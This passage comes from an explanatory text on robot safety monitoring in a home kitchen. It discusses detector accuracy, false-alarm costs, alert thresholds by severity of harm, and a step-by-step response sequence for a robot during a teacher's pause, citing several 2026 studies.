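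Overall accuracy can hide the opposite problem, missed dangers. If 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, about 4% of the video frames were unsafe. The best model classified 73% of all frames correctly, but none of the 96 set-ups recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe ones. These were small models without special training for the task, so larger ones may do better.

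False alarms can also be more common in use than in calibration. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, set a simple monitor to flag 5% of successful attempts, and on new attempts it flagged about 7%. They then worked out how many false alarms the robot could afford if it stopped and started again after each one. With *p* as the share of attempts that fail, the highest affordable rate is:

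*p* / (1 − *p*) × (average time saved per failure / cost of a false alarm)

In one simulated test, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor saved time equal to 0.079 restarts per failure, while each false alarm wasted time equal to 1.24 restarts, including the extra attempt. The monitor would therefore save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1%, but the actual rate was 7%. This calculation counts only time. Preventing an injury matters much more, so more false alarms are acceptable in a kitchen robot, particularly if its response to them causes little delay.

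### Cheap responses first

The least disruptive response is usually a brief halt. Suppose one in ten dangerous states would injure somebody if the robot carried on. After an alarm that is right 4.5% of the time, the probability of injury is then 0.45%. Using the earlier figures, this is well above the 0.01% that justifies a halt but below the 0.625% that justifies alerting a busy teacher. The robot should therefore halt and check again without alerting the teacher.

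*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) divides the work similarly. A fast model checks for warning signs, such as a person or object within 50 centimetres of the robot, and a slower model reasons about distance, direction and speed. Suppose the slower model confirms 90% of the real dangers and 5% of the false alarms. Of the 2,093 original alarms, about 185 would remain, and 46% of those would be correct. This assumes the slower model doesn't simply repeat the fast model's mistakes, as it might if both relied on the same blurred image.

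If 72 false alarms an hour each stop the arm for five seconds, the robot loses six minutes of every hour, which most owners would probably accept. If each alarm stopped it for a minute, the robot would be permanently stopped.

The alert threshold should also depend on the severity of the harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* sorts hazards into four levels. With the same costs for interrupting the teacher, a kitchen robot might use three:

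| Possible harm | Cost | Probability needed for an alert during a pause | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chipped plate | 10 | 62.5% | A light on the arm |
| A minor burn | 100 | 6.25% | A squeeze from a wristband |
| A serious cut | 1,000 | 0.625% | The wristband and a spoken warning |

For a harm 100 times worse than a serious cut, the threshold would be about 1 in 16,000, and almost every alert would be a false alarm. Dangers like that need physical precautions, such as locking the knives away when a child is at home.

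*Assessing Vision-Language Models* counts a warning as useful only if it leaves enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin. An arm might need one second in total, while a teacher at the sink with wet hands might need ten. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a real robot caught 8 of 11 failures at a stove task, typically two seconds before the operator ended the attempt. That would be enough time for the arm to halt, but not for the teacher to step in. The monitor also raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts, but eight attempts are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

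### The sequence during a pause

Together, these responses form a sequence for the robot to follow after the teacher presses "pause". Researchers have tested parts of most steps, but not the whole sequence.

| Step | In the kitchen | Tested | Still a design proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep to approved actions | The robot puts away cups | Faulkner and colleagues' AMPS, in simulation and, inconclusively, on a real robot | Leaving the knife in the rack if it has no approved action |
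| 2. Halt or retreat | It stops or backs away from the child | Chen and colleagues' robot, in simulation and on a real arm | Doing this during a teaching pause |
| 3. Alert | It squeezes the teacher's wristband | Mullen and colleagues' wristband and Jiang and colleagues' alerts, with busy people | Using the alert for danger, with thresholds for severity |
| 4. Wait | It stays in the safest position it can reach | Faulkner and colleagues' robot, which waited until a camera detected the teacher | A time limit that depends on the danger |
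| 5. Escalate | It calls another adult | Hoque and colleagues' allocation of several people to a fleet | Passing on an alert that nobody has answered |
| 6. Record | It stores a safety event, not a "bad" | – | The whole step |

The second step doesn't always require a full halt. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to reject tasks that could end in irreversible harm. For preventable hazards, the system marks a region of space to avoid and steers the arm around it. They tested the system in simulation and in the real world.

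If the danger remains, the robot alerts the teacher and waits. How long it waits should depend on how quickly the situation could get worse. A knife lying on the counter might allow 30 seconds before the robot calls someone else, but a pan slipping from the gripper allows almost none, so the robot should call both people at once. If each person independently has an 80% chance of responding in time, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But a loud extractor fan could stop both from hearing the alert, so the second person should get it another way, such as by phone.

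Somebody has to confirm that they are responding to the alarm, as with a handover between teachers. Pressing "I'm coming" could stop further calls, but the alarm should resume if nobody arrives.

When the robot halts because of risk, it should store the same information as for a takeover, plus the estimated risk and whether the teaching was paused. It should not count the halt as the teacher's disapproval. Suppose the robot halts three times because a child is near the knife drawer. If the learner records three "bad" marks for using the drawer, it may start leaving knives on the counter, which is more dangerous. The learner should treat the halt as a break, as it does with a stop, and leave its estimate of the task unchanged.

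UniIntervene++ adds every human override to its store of demonstrations. The kitchen robot should leave out purely protective movements, such as pulling the arm away from a child, unless the teacher later approves them.

The robot can use these records to improve its risk estimates, but after a successful halt, nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could return their simulator to the moment of an alarm and try each response in turn, but a real incident with a child in a kitchen can't be replayed. If the robot counted every halt without an injury as a false alarm, its successful halts would gradually make it less cautious. It should ask the person who responded whether anyone was in danger, waiting until the end of the pause if they are busy.
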